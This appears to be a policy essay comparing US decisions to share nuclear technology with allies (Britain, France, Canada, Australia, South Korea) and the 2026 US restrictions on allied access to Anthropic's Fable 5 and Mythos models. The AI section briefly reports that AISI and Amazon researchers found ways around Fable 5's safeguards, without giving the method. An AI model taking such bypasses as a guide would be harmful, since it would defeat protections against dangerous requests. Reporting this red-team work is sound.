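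The US Navy ruled out selling Canada an American design, which left Canada to choose between Britain's Trafalgar class and France's Rubis class. The Trafalgar's reactor descended from the plant that the United States had sold Britain for Dreadnought, so Britain needed American consent under the 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement to pass the technology on, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 05 July 1988 vol 136 cc529-30W* (1988). By December 1987, the United States had agreed that Canada could see enough information to make its choice. Congress would have to approve the transfer of equipment and materials, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 15 December 1987 vol 491 cc713-4WA* (1987).

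The Pentagon, the US Navy and the Department of Energy all opposed the transfer. The navy wanted to be able to assume that any unidentified submarine under the Arctic ice was Soviet. The Pentagon pointed out that no state had ever withdrawn nuclear fuel from international inspection to use it in a submarine. It feared that Canada would set a precedent for Brazil and Argentina, which were using submarine plans to justify uninspected nuclear programmes. It also expected the submarines to take money from the conventional forces that Canada had promised to NATO.

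Rickover's old reactor office, part of the Department of Energy, doubted that Canada had the industry to run naval reactors safely. An accident on a Canadian submarine could have led foreign ports to turn away American ships, and about 40 percent of the US Navy's vessels were nuclear-powered. The State Department gave the plan lukewarm support, mainly to avoid refusing two close allies.

President Reagan approved the transfer in April 1988, after a personal letter from Margaret Thatcher. American negotiators then spent more than six months explaining to the Canadians how to train crews, test components and regulate suppliers, and what this would cost. Canada accepted most of the conditions. It even agreed to keep its fuel under international inspection until it was loaded into a submarine.

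Support in Canada collapsed anyway. Critics showed that the government had overlooked billions of dollars in industrial costs, and by February 1989 polls found 71 percent of Canadians opposed. The government cut the order to five or six submarines, then dropped it that spring. Meanwhile, the US Senate Armed Services Committee had set its own tough conditions.

Brubaker concluded that the American opponents "had prevailed", though he admitted that nobody knew how much the negotiations had influenced Canada. Cost and public opinion are probably enough to explain the result. Canada also gave up the French submarine, which was cheaper and used a reactor France had developed itself.

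### South Korea's requests and Trump's approval

President Moon Jae-in reportedly asked President Trump in 2017 whether South Korea could buy a nuclear submarine. Trump seemed enthusiastic, but nothing followed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Seoul's Nuclear Submarine Breakthrough*. In 2020, a South Korean official asked for submarine fuel, and the United States reportedly replied that it would not supply the fuel to any country, including allies (Park, in *South Korea's request for submarine nuclear fuel from US denied*). The next year, the United States announced AUKUS, and the Biden administration called the Australian transfer a "one-off".

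American officials feared that a naval reactor programme could lead to a bomb. South Korea had begun secret work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure.

President Lee Jae Myung asked again when he met Trump in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025. Lee said that diesel submarines were less able to track North Korean and Chinese submarines, and that South Korean nuclear-powered submarines could reduce the American military's burden (Free Malaysia Today, *South Korea’s Lee asks Trump to allow fuel for nuclear-powered submarines*, 2025). Trump announced his approval on social media the next morning. The United States Studies Centre's *President Trump approves Korean version of AUKUS* describes the decision as apparently spur-of-the-moment.

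In a joint fact sheet with South Korea in November 2025, the United States also backed a process that would lead to South Korea enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civil purposes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025). This may worry nonproliferation specialists more than the submarines, because a country that can enrich uranium for power stations can use the same technology to make weapons-grade uranium.

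| | Australia | South Korea, as planned in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | American and British, in sealed power units | A small reactor that Seoul will procure itself |
| Fuel | Weapons-grade uranium | Uranium enriched to below 20 percent |
| Place of construction | American yards, then Adelaide | South Korea |
| Agreement with the United States | In force since January 2025 | None yet |
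| First submarine in service | 2032 | Late 2030s |

South Korea's arms agency approved the plan for nuclear-powered submarines on 6 November 2026. It intends to choose a shipbuilder in the first half of 2027 and sign a contract by the end of that year. According to The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), Seoul has American consent to use uranium enriched to below 20 percent. Media reports suggest Seoul will build at least three submarines for about 28.9 trillion won ($21.3 billion), but the government has not settled the price.

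It is still unclear where South Korea will get the fuel for its planned nuclear-powered submarines. Davenport (2026), in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, interprets the government's May 2026 plan to mean that South Korea will produce the fuel itself. According to other reports, Seoul wants to buy it from the United States, and South Korean officials were still seeking an American fuel deal in November.

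Trump originally wrote that a Korean-owned shipyard in Philadelphia would build the submarine. South Korea's defence minister replied that the yard could not, and the May plan says that South Korea will build the submarines at home. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that the South Koreans proceeded on that understanding at talks in Seoul in June 2026, and that the Americans "didn't elaborate further". Building in Korea would also avoid some American legal hurdles, such as the need for Congress to pass a law before the United States could transfer a naval vessel of more than 3,000 tons built in Philadelphia.

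Even a submarine built in South Korea needs a new agreement to run on American fuel, because the 2015 nuclear agreement between the two countries bars military use of American material. Seoul wants a separate arrangement under Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers military cooperation, and cites AUKUS as the precedent. The president cannot approve the cooperation alone, because Congress must review the agreement, as Just Security's *Legal and Policy Options for a U.S-South Korea Nuclear Submarine Program* explains.

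Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and South Korean analysts expect them to examine nuclear transfers more closely. By then Washington and Seoul had held one vice-ministerial consultation on the submarines, according to *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026). Frederick Fleitz, a former chief of staff of the US National Security Council, said the commitments "seemed to have stalled".

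South Korea must also agree on inspections. In September it formally asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to begin consultations under Article 14, the clause Australia is using (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, has warned that talk of nuclear weapons in South Korea could complicate the negotiations (Lee, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, 2026).

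### What separated the refusals from the approvals

In 1961 France had tested only four devices and may not have met the technical standard that Britain met in 1958. That cannot explain why the United States refused to help until 1970, because France had a hydrogen bomb by then. Britain coordinated its nuclear plans with the United States, while de Gaulle was withdrawing France from NATO's command. The United States began helping France after new presidents took office in both countries. Even then, Kissinger could slow down the advice France received whenever he liked, while Britain had a treaty that Congress had reviewed.

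Canada and Australia are a closer comparison than France and Britain. Both were trusted allies without nuclear weapons, and both wanted a British design that contained American technology. But Canada planned to patrol waters where the US Navy did not want other navies, while Australia offered the US Navy a base in a region where it wanted help. Australia was also willing to pay far more, which probably mattered most, since Reagan did approve the Canadian plan.

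South Korea had the same alliance, the same enemy and the same American president in 2020 as in 2025. By 2025, however, AUKUS had ended the American policy of supplying submarine fuel only to Britain, and North Korea had unveiled a nuclear-powered submarine. Seoul also promised at the 2025 summit to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. It is not publicly known which of these persuaded Trump. Australia signed its first reactor agreement about ten weeks after the AUKUS announcement, but South Korea still had none a year after Trump's announcement.

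## Which conditions explain when states share

Several things had changed by the time Trump approved South Korea's submarines, so that case alone cannot show which of them persuaded him. Comparing it with the others narrows the possibilities, provided each condition is precise enough for a case to fail it. Seven conditions are plausible:

- Growing threat: the supplier and the recipient face the same adversary, which has become more dangerous to the supplier in the past two or three years.
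- Capability: the recipient can already make the technology, or could do so alone within a few years.
- Return: the recipient offers something the supplier wants, such as materials, knowledge, money or bases.
- Trusted security: the supplier's officials believe that the recipient can keep the secret.
- Supplier control: after the transfer, the supplier can still limit what the recipient does, for example by guarding the technology, withholding parts or forbidding onward transfer.
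- No coercion: the supplier does not expect to use or threaten military force against the recipient.
- Authority: the head of the supplier's government wants to share, and the legislature has permitted it.

The table applies these conditions to eight American decisions. Some of the scores are matters of judgement, especially those on trust.

| | Britain, 1946 | Britain, 1958 | NATO hosts, from 1957 | France, 1958–69 | France, from 1970 | Canada, 1987–89 | Australia, from 2021 | South Korea, from 2025 |
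|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing threat | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, from 1960 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Some | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted security | Disputed | Mostly | No | Disputed | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Supplier control | None | Weak | Full | None | Some | Some | Strong | Unsettled |
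| No coercion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | No | Yes | Disputed | No | President only | President only | Yes | President only |
| Result | Refused | Designs and materials | Bombs under American guard | No weapon designs | Secret technical advice | Approved, then Canada cancelled | Reactors agreed, none delivered | Approved, no agreement yet |

### Necessary, helpful or merely present

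A recipient does not generally need to be close to a capability before an ally shares it. The United States agreed to supply naval reactors to Australia, which had never built one, and stationed bombs in NATO countries that had no nuclear weapons of their own. Congress required substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons only for the most sensitive weapon exchanges, and it knew when it wrote this requirement that Britain could meet it. Having the capability does not guarantee help either. France had the bomb from 1960 but waited ten more years for help with its nuclear forces.

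The recipient's capability seems to matter mainly because it affects how much control the supplier keeps. Britain and France, which could build their own weapons, received knowledge. Belgium and Australia could not build the technology, so Belgium got bombs under American guard and Australia was promised reactors with the fuel sealed inside. Supplier control therefore looks necessary for sharing when the recipient lacks the capability, and helpful but not necessary when the recipient has it.

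Every recipient offered something in return, so this condition may be necessary. But almost any ally can offer something, so the amount probably matters more. France offered little in 1970 beyond the hope of a friendlier foreign policy, and it received advice a little at a time. A valuable return is not sufficient either. Britain had uranium in 1946 that the United States badly wanted, and Washington later obtained it without giving up any weapon designs.

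A growing threat helps explain when the United States shared, but not with whom. After Sputnik, it offered Britain weapon designs and West Germany bombs kept under guard, but refused to help France with weapons, although all three faced the same Soviet Union. A threat also explains only part of the Soviet Union's help to China. Kroenig recounts that Moscow lent China key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland after a crisis over Taiwan. The help ended in 1960, although the United States was still an enemy of both countries. A new threat can start an exchange between partners who already want one, but it does not keep a failing partnership together.

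The United States did not expect to fight any of these allies, including the ones it refused. Coercion was therefore absent in every case, and testing whether its absence affects sharing would require cases of states that were not allies. Milder pressure did not rule out sharing. In 1956 the United States used Britain's financial weakness to force it out of Suez, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defense Agreement less than two years later.

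Legal authority to share seems necessary for an open and lasting exchange. Without it, Eisenhower had to withdraw his 1956 offer to Britain, and Nixon kept his help to France secret and limited. A legislature's refusal can also apply to allies indiscriminately. The McMahon Act cut off Canada as well as Britain, as the UK Defence Journal notes, so it is weak evidence of what Congress thought of either country.

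South Korea has the president's approval but no agreement for Congress to review. Bahk reports that a South Korean defence official, asked about closer scrutiny in Congress, pointed to both parties' long-standing support for the alliance.

Explaining a decision to share by saying that the president and Congress agreed to it is somewhat circular. Authority deserves separate treatment from the other conditions only because the president and Congress can disagree, which explains why a president's promise so often took years to become a treaty, or never did.

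### Britain shared codes in 1946 and lost the bomb

The United States shared one of its most closely held secrets with Britain in the same months that it withdrew from their atomic partnership. On 5 March 1946, five months before Truman signed the McMahon Act, the two countries agreed to share signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting and decoding other countries' communications. The US signals intelligence agency, the NSA, describes the agreement in its *UKUSA Agreement Release* as a reaffirmation of wartime cooperation.

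Each side promised to supply its intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The main text, quoted by the intelligence oversight project GUARDINT, covers everything from collecting messages to breaking the codes and translating the results. Subject to exceptions in the main agreement, each side also had to keep the other informed about its codebreaking methods and try to supply copies of its equipment on request. The two sides therefore shared the means of producing intelligence as well as the intelligence itself, whereas Truman refused to share the means of producing plutonium with Britain.

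The two governments protected the material with joint rules rather than relying on goodwill. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) restricted it to people who needed it for their work and had been formally told of its source. Each side kept a list of these people and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were. Each side also had to show the other its own security regulations before issuing them. A commander who wanted to attack a target found through codebreaking first had to send a reconnaissance aircraft or arrange some other deception, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack.

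Intelligence and atomic cooperation make an unusually close comparison because the two countries were working out both at the same time. NSA's *Outline of British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) shows that their intelligence boards approved a draft on 1 November 1945, and Truman and Attlee signed their memorandum on atomic cooperation later that month. The joint security rules for intelligence are dated 26 February 1946, the month news broke of the Soviet spy ring in Canada. That news helped harden the McMahon bill but did not stop the intelligence agreement. The partners extended the agreement to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

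A general distrust of British security therefore cannot explain why the United States withheld its atomic secrets, but differences between intelligence and atomic sharing could. The intelligence boards made their agreement in secret and did not need a vote in Congress. Britain gave the United States intercepted messages every day in return, and the two countries divided the world's communications between them to avoid duplicating work. Either side could respond to a breach by ending the exchange. The exchange also did not help Britain build a weapon.

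Trust may depend on the subject. A few hundred vetted codebreakers are easier to protect than a plutonium plant with thousands of workers, and American officials thought Britain was too exposed to attack for such plants. The comparison does not refute this, but it shows that trusting an ally with one secret was not enough for sharing another. Trust was not always necessary either, because the United States stationed bombs in NATO countries whose security worried Congress, then added locks to the bombs. Trust seems to help, and it matters more when the supplier has less control.

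### How far eight cases can go

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but the table covers only eight cases. Even comparing Britain in 1946 with Britain in 1958 does not isolate a cause, because five of the seven conditions improved in between. Comparing France before and after 1970 is a little better, because France had the same alliance, the same enemy and the bomb in both periods, while France and the United States both changed presidents. But it is hard to separate the effect of the new presidents' views from the effect of their policies.

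A single case can show that a condition is not necessary or not sufficient. Australia received technology without meeting the capability condition, so capability is not necessary. Having something to offer in return is not sufficient, because Britain was refused even though it had uranium to offer. But there are too few cases to prove that a condition was necessary just because every recipient met it, or to determine how much each condition mattered.

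The cases are also connected. All of them involve the same supplier, and South Korea now cites AUKUS as its precedent, so an early decision may have caused a later one. The cases leave out allies that never asked or that Washington discouraged in private. Anyone who scores Britain's security in 1958 already knows that the United States decided to share, so they are more likely to score it generously. The pattern linking capability and control is open to the same doubt, because it was drawn from these cases and has not been tested on new ones.

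### Kroenig's study of sensitive nuclear assistance

Kroenig looked for the causes of sharing in a much larger dataset. According to IGERT, an American research training programme that supported his doctoral work, he paired states able to supply sensitive nuclear assistance with states that had no nuclear weapons, from 1951 to 2000. He could then compare the pairs in which one state helped the other with the far more numerous pairs in which no help was given.

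He found three strategic influences on whether a supplier helped another state. A supplier was less likely to help a state it had the military power to invade, and more likely to help one that shared an enemy with it. It was also less likely to help any state if it depended on a superpower for its own security, because the superpower would object. France's help to Israel illustrates all three. France had little prospect of invading Israel, both countries were hostile to Egypt, and France could ignore American objections.

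Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a summary of the study, reports that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply such help. Economic motives seemed to matter little. This counts against any theory in which states simply sell their secrets, though they could still share them in return for something other than money.

The data contain few transfers. Kroenig lists only twelve recipients, and France, China and Pakistan account for eleven of the fourteen supplier-recipient pairs, so the results may partly reflect the policies of three governments. The influences also have exceptions. Italy and West Germany relied on American protection, but Italy helped Iraq with reprocessing and West Germany helped Brazil with reprocessing and enrichment. The Soviet Union helped China even though it was a superpower.

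None of the cases in the table above counts as sensitive nuclear assistance in his data:

- Britain in 1958 and France in 1970 already had nuclear weapons, and his definition covers only help to states without them.
- The bombs in NATO countries stayed in American custody, and he does not count aircraft or missiles that could deliver a weapon.
- The Australian and South Korean decisions came after 2000, and Canada never received a reactor.

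AUKUS would be hard to classify even if the data ran to the present. Kroenig's definition excludes help with research and power reactors but includes significant quantities of weapons-grade material. He cites the international inspectors' rule of thumb that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a basic bomb, and a submarine's reactor holds far more. The transfer would therefore fit the wording of his definition, but probably not its purpose, which is to capture what a state needs to build an arsenal. Australia would have to cut open a sealed unit to use the fuel in weapons.

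His reasoning still helps explain the cases he leaves out. If a supplier mainly fears that a new nuclear power will be harder to coerce, it has already lost most of that leverage once the recipient has the bomb. Helping Britain in 1958 therefore reduced American leverage much less than helping West Germany would have. This would also explain why the substantial progress test suited American interests.

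Kroenig also studied the effect of sensitive assistance, using records on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, he estimated that it made a state without nuclear weapons about eight times as likely to acquire them in a given year. Among the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, it made acquisition about four times as likely. A substantial industrial base had a much larger effect, making acquisition roughly thirty times as likely.

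These estimates depend on three countries, because only Israel, China and Pakistan both received such help and acquired weapons in that period. The result stayed statistically significant when Kroenig removed any one of them, but not when he removed any two. The other nine recipients had no nuclear weapons by 2000, although North Korea tested one in 2006.

### Fuhrmann's study of civil nuclear cooperation

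Civil nuclear agreements are much more common than weapon transfers, so they allow a firmer statistical test. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers used them to strengthen their allies and to build ties with the enemies of their enemies. Democracies also used them to support other democracies. He found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers mainly follow international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons.

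His study covers only transfers for peaceful purposes, which leaves out the Mutual Defense Agreement, NATO's bombs and the AUKUS reactors. It also measures agreements, and a government can sign one as a friendly gesture and deliver little. Even so, two studies with different definitions and data both found that states help those who share their enemies, which makes it less likely that the shared enemies in the American cases are a coincidence. But neither finding concerns a sudden increase in the threat, and neither study was designed to test trust in a recipient's security or the role of a legislature.

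### Sharing to keep an ally from building its own

On a rival view, a supplier shares because it does not want the recipient to develop the technology itself, whereas the explanations so far treat sharing as a drawback the supplier accepts for some other benefit. An ally that feels unprotected may start its own programme. If the supplier offers protection, or the use of a finished weapon, the ally has less reason to pay for a weapon of its own. The supplier can also threaten to withdraw the offer if the ally starts building one.

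Historians have given this motive more weight recently. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* describes new studies that treat nonproliferation as a central aim of American strategy in the Cold War. Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance*, which van Hooft reviews, examines how a protector can keep its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, mainly in West Germany, Japan and South Korea. Cleary similarly argues that Washington, by offering or withholding cooperation, can persuade a country that a plant for making nuclear fuel is not worth the loss of American support.

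If the United States shared technology mainly to keep allies from building it themselves, it should have shared most with allies that could build it but had not yet done so. West Germany in the late 1950s fits this pattern well. Britain in 1958 and France in 1970 do not, because they already had the bomb. Australia in 2021 does not either, because it was not about to build a naval reactor. South Korea fits only in part. American fuel could give Seoul less reason to make its own, but Washington has also backed South Korean enrichment.

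Sharing restrained Britain in a weaker sense, by making it more dependent on the United States. American officials may have welcomed this dependence, but the Soviet threat and British pressure are enough to explain the 1958 agreement.

Whether sharing restrains anyone also depends on what the supplier shares. Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even training scientists or supplying power reactors makes the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. He argues in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that civil help creates experts and a bureaucracy with an interest in nuclear technology, which makes a government more willing to start a weapons programme. In Kroenig's tests, by contrast, countries that had received help with a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, perhaps because they had given up the option in exchange for the help. Fuhrmann measured civil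 help by agreements and Kroenig by assistance with building a reactor, and their disagreement is unresolved.

There is less dispute that enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs make a bomb easier to build. Kroenig also found that states with a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the evidence for this was weaker than for his main result. A supplier that wants to restrain an ally therefore has good reason to offer protection or finished equipment and to withhold those plants and designs. The guarded bombs in West Germany and the sealed reactors for Australia both fit this reasoning, although only West Germany gave Washington much reason to fear an independent weapons programme.

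## Allied access to American frontier AI in 2026

A developer that lets an ally use an AI model over a network supplies a finished product but keeps the means of making it in its own country. Hosted access should therefore be the easiest kind of AI sharing to allow, by the same reasoning that led the United States to guard its bombs in West Germany and seal its reactors for Australia. For eighteen days in June 2026, however, the United States barred hosted access to two of its most capable models, with no exception for any ally.

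### What allies had before June

In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would test advanced models together. The agreement did not give either institute a right to access models, so the British institute, now called AISI, could examine an American model before release only if the developer chose to provide it.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export advanced model weights, with exceptions for close allies. The rule did not restrict hosted access. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

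Anthropic launched its Mythos model in early April 2026. It said publicly that the model was too dangerous for general release because of what it could do in a cyberattack (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). It gave selected companies and agencies hosted access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* interprets as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. The European Commission had only recently gained access when the June order came, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

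AISI had a different kind of access: it tested models before release, looking for ways around the safeguards that stop them from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists AISI, the US government and private groups among those that tested Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, for thousands of hours in total.

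On the same day that Anthropic widened Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would show the American government certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified threshold determines which models this covers, so an allied government cannot tell in advance when it will have to wait. RUSI points out that the European Union's power to evaluate models, by contrast, rests on a published law, although developers are reluctant to give early access to a body that also regulates them.

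### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

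Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

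Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons under the export rules. A British citizen with permanent residency in Boston could therefore have used Fable 5 lawfully if Anthropic had kept it running, but a British intelligence officer in London could not. Like the McMahon Act, the order had no exemption for close allies, including those in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of the 1946 codebreaking agreement. It covered allied nationals, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), and foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

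AISI thus lost access to models whose safeguards it had just helped to test. Chatham House warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence and cooperation that governments need in a shared crisis. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the shutdown also affected the NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos.

It is doubtful that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code behind it. An engineer in London who asks Fable 5 to check some code receives only an answer, not the model's weights. In 2026 Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

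The department could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Under the export rules, giving a finished computer program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting technology, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

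Members of Congress questioned the order's legal basis in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department and the Pentagon, which deal with allies every day, therefore had no formal chance to object.

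### Who found the flaw

Early reports raised the possibility that AISI had prompted the order. On 9 June one of its researchers announced his team had made substantial progress towards a general method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The Stack reported this alongside the order but said any connection was unclear.

Anthropic gave a different explanation in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended. It said the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes Amazon as saying that it does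 not share details of such discussions.

Anthropic had spent two weeks going through the report with Amazon and the government, so its account of the source is probably reliable. AISI's findings might have added to officials' concern, but there is no good evidence that they caused the order. If the findings had caused it, allied institutes would have had a reason to keep quiet about flaws they found.

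Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor deserves more caution because the company wanted its product back on sale, but it did have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown the Amazon report by Anthropic, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings.

### Britain asks for an exemption

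Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House over the following weekend to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would probably apply to all countries.

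Another official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", because Washington was trying to make the models safe for users everywhere (reposted by the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). On this account, the order was like a product recall and implied nothing about Britain's trustworthiness.

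A safety recall would have applied to everyone, but the order left Americans free to use a model that officials considered unsafe. If the danger was foreign intelligence services, nationality mattered, but Washington also had good reason to treat Britain differently from China. Speed may explain the blanket ban better than either argument. Lutnick acted one day after Jassy's call, and exempting Britain would have brought requests from Canada, Japan and others.

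Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, criticized the order, complaining that the administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the ban affected national defence because drones and cybersecurity systems now use the most capable models. The Next Web also described hospitals and banks losing a tool they had built into their work. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. The greater worry was that Washington could also ban a model that British organisations had relied on for years.

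Starmer and Trump attended the G7 summit at Évian in France that week. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on a single provider. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models, but they were still working it out, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. RUSI found that the leaders' meeting with the heads of AI companies did not address the June order and settled nothing. No ally regained access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 at the summit.

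### American organisations first

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). All of them were American. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

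The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Access now depended on whether the US government had approved a person's employer, and it had not approved any allied employers. A British engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but one working for the British government in London could not.

The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Because OpenAI complied voluntarily, there was no export order to challenge in court.

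Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lifted it for exports and for foreigners inside the United States. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over access to Mythos 5, the stronger model, for the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Allies no longer needed a licence to use Mythos 5, but they still had to wait for an informal decision in Washington.

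| Who could use the models in practice | 9 to 12 June | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public (Fable 5) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Allied public (Fable 5) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approved American organisations (Mythos 5) | Some | No | Yes, including foreign staff | Yes |
| Allied organisations (Mythos 5) | Some | No | No | Depended on further talks |

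When Anthropic announced the return of the models, it promised the US government that it would give chosen agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them test, and provide computing power for the work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, interprets this as an effort to settle security concerns before a release and so avoid another shutdown. In the announcement, Anthropic made no similar promise to AISI or any other allied body.

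### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it, although similar American organisations had, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In June Washington had cut off ordinary customers as well as governments, whereas in September the British public could still use Fable 5, but AISI lost the chance to examine a new model before its release.

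Reports disagree about who made this decision. According to the Financial Times, Anthropic declined to submit the model. But the White House also wanted American agencies to examine new models before AISI did. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that an order to stop sharing new models with British officials led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, while other reports describe a request. The Financial Times account and the reports of a request could both be true, because Anthropic had lost two models for most of June and had good reason to follow the White House's wishes without a formal order.

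Britain need not lose much by testing second if it has enough time before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to release it on 1 November. American agencies could test it for the first 30 days, and AISI would still have a month to find problems that the developer could fix before launch. If the release date were 3 October, AISI would have about two days. It could still study the model after release, but it could no longer influence the safeguards in place at launch.

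Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was not serious.

The White House reversed course within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Narayan. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American, so Britain had needed Washington's agreement to test the company's unreleased models.

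McBride's prediction was wrong in the short run, but the dependence he described remained, because AISI got back an informal arrangement that the White House had already suspended once. Britain apparently did not have to soften its own position to get it back. Butcher reports that Narayan was preparing a speech for the next day saying that developers must strengthen their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves.

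### What allies did next

The June order strengthened the case for efforts already under way in Europe to depend less on American models. The British government had a £500 million fund for home-grown developers. According to RUSI, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had recently announced that it would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had also announced a package to develop European AI tools and the computing infrastructure behind them. Even if these efforts succeed, they will take years, and AISI would still need access to American models to know what risks those models pose.

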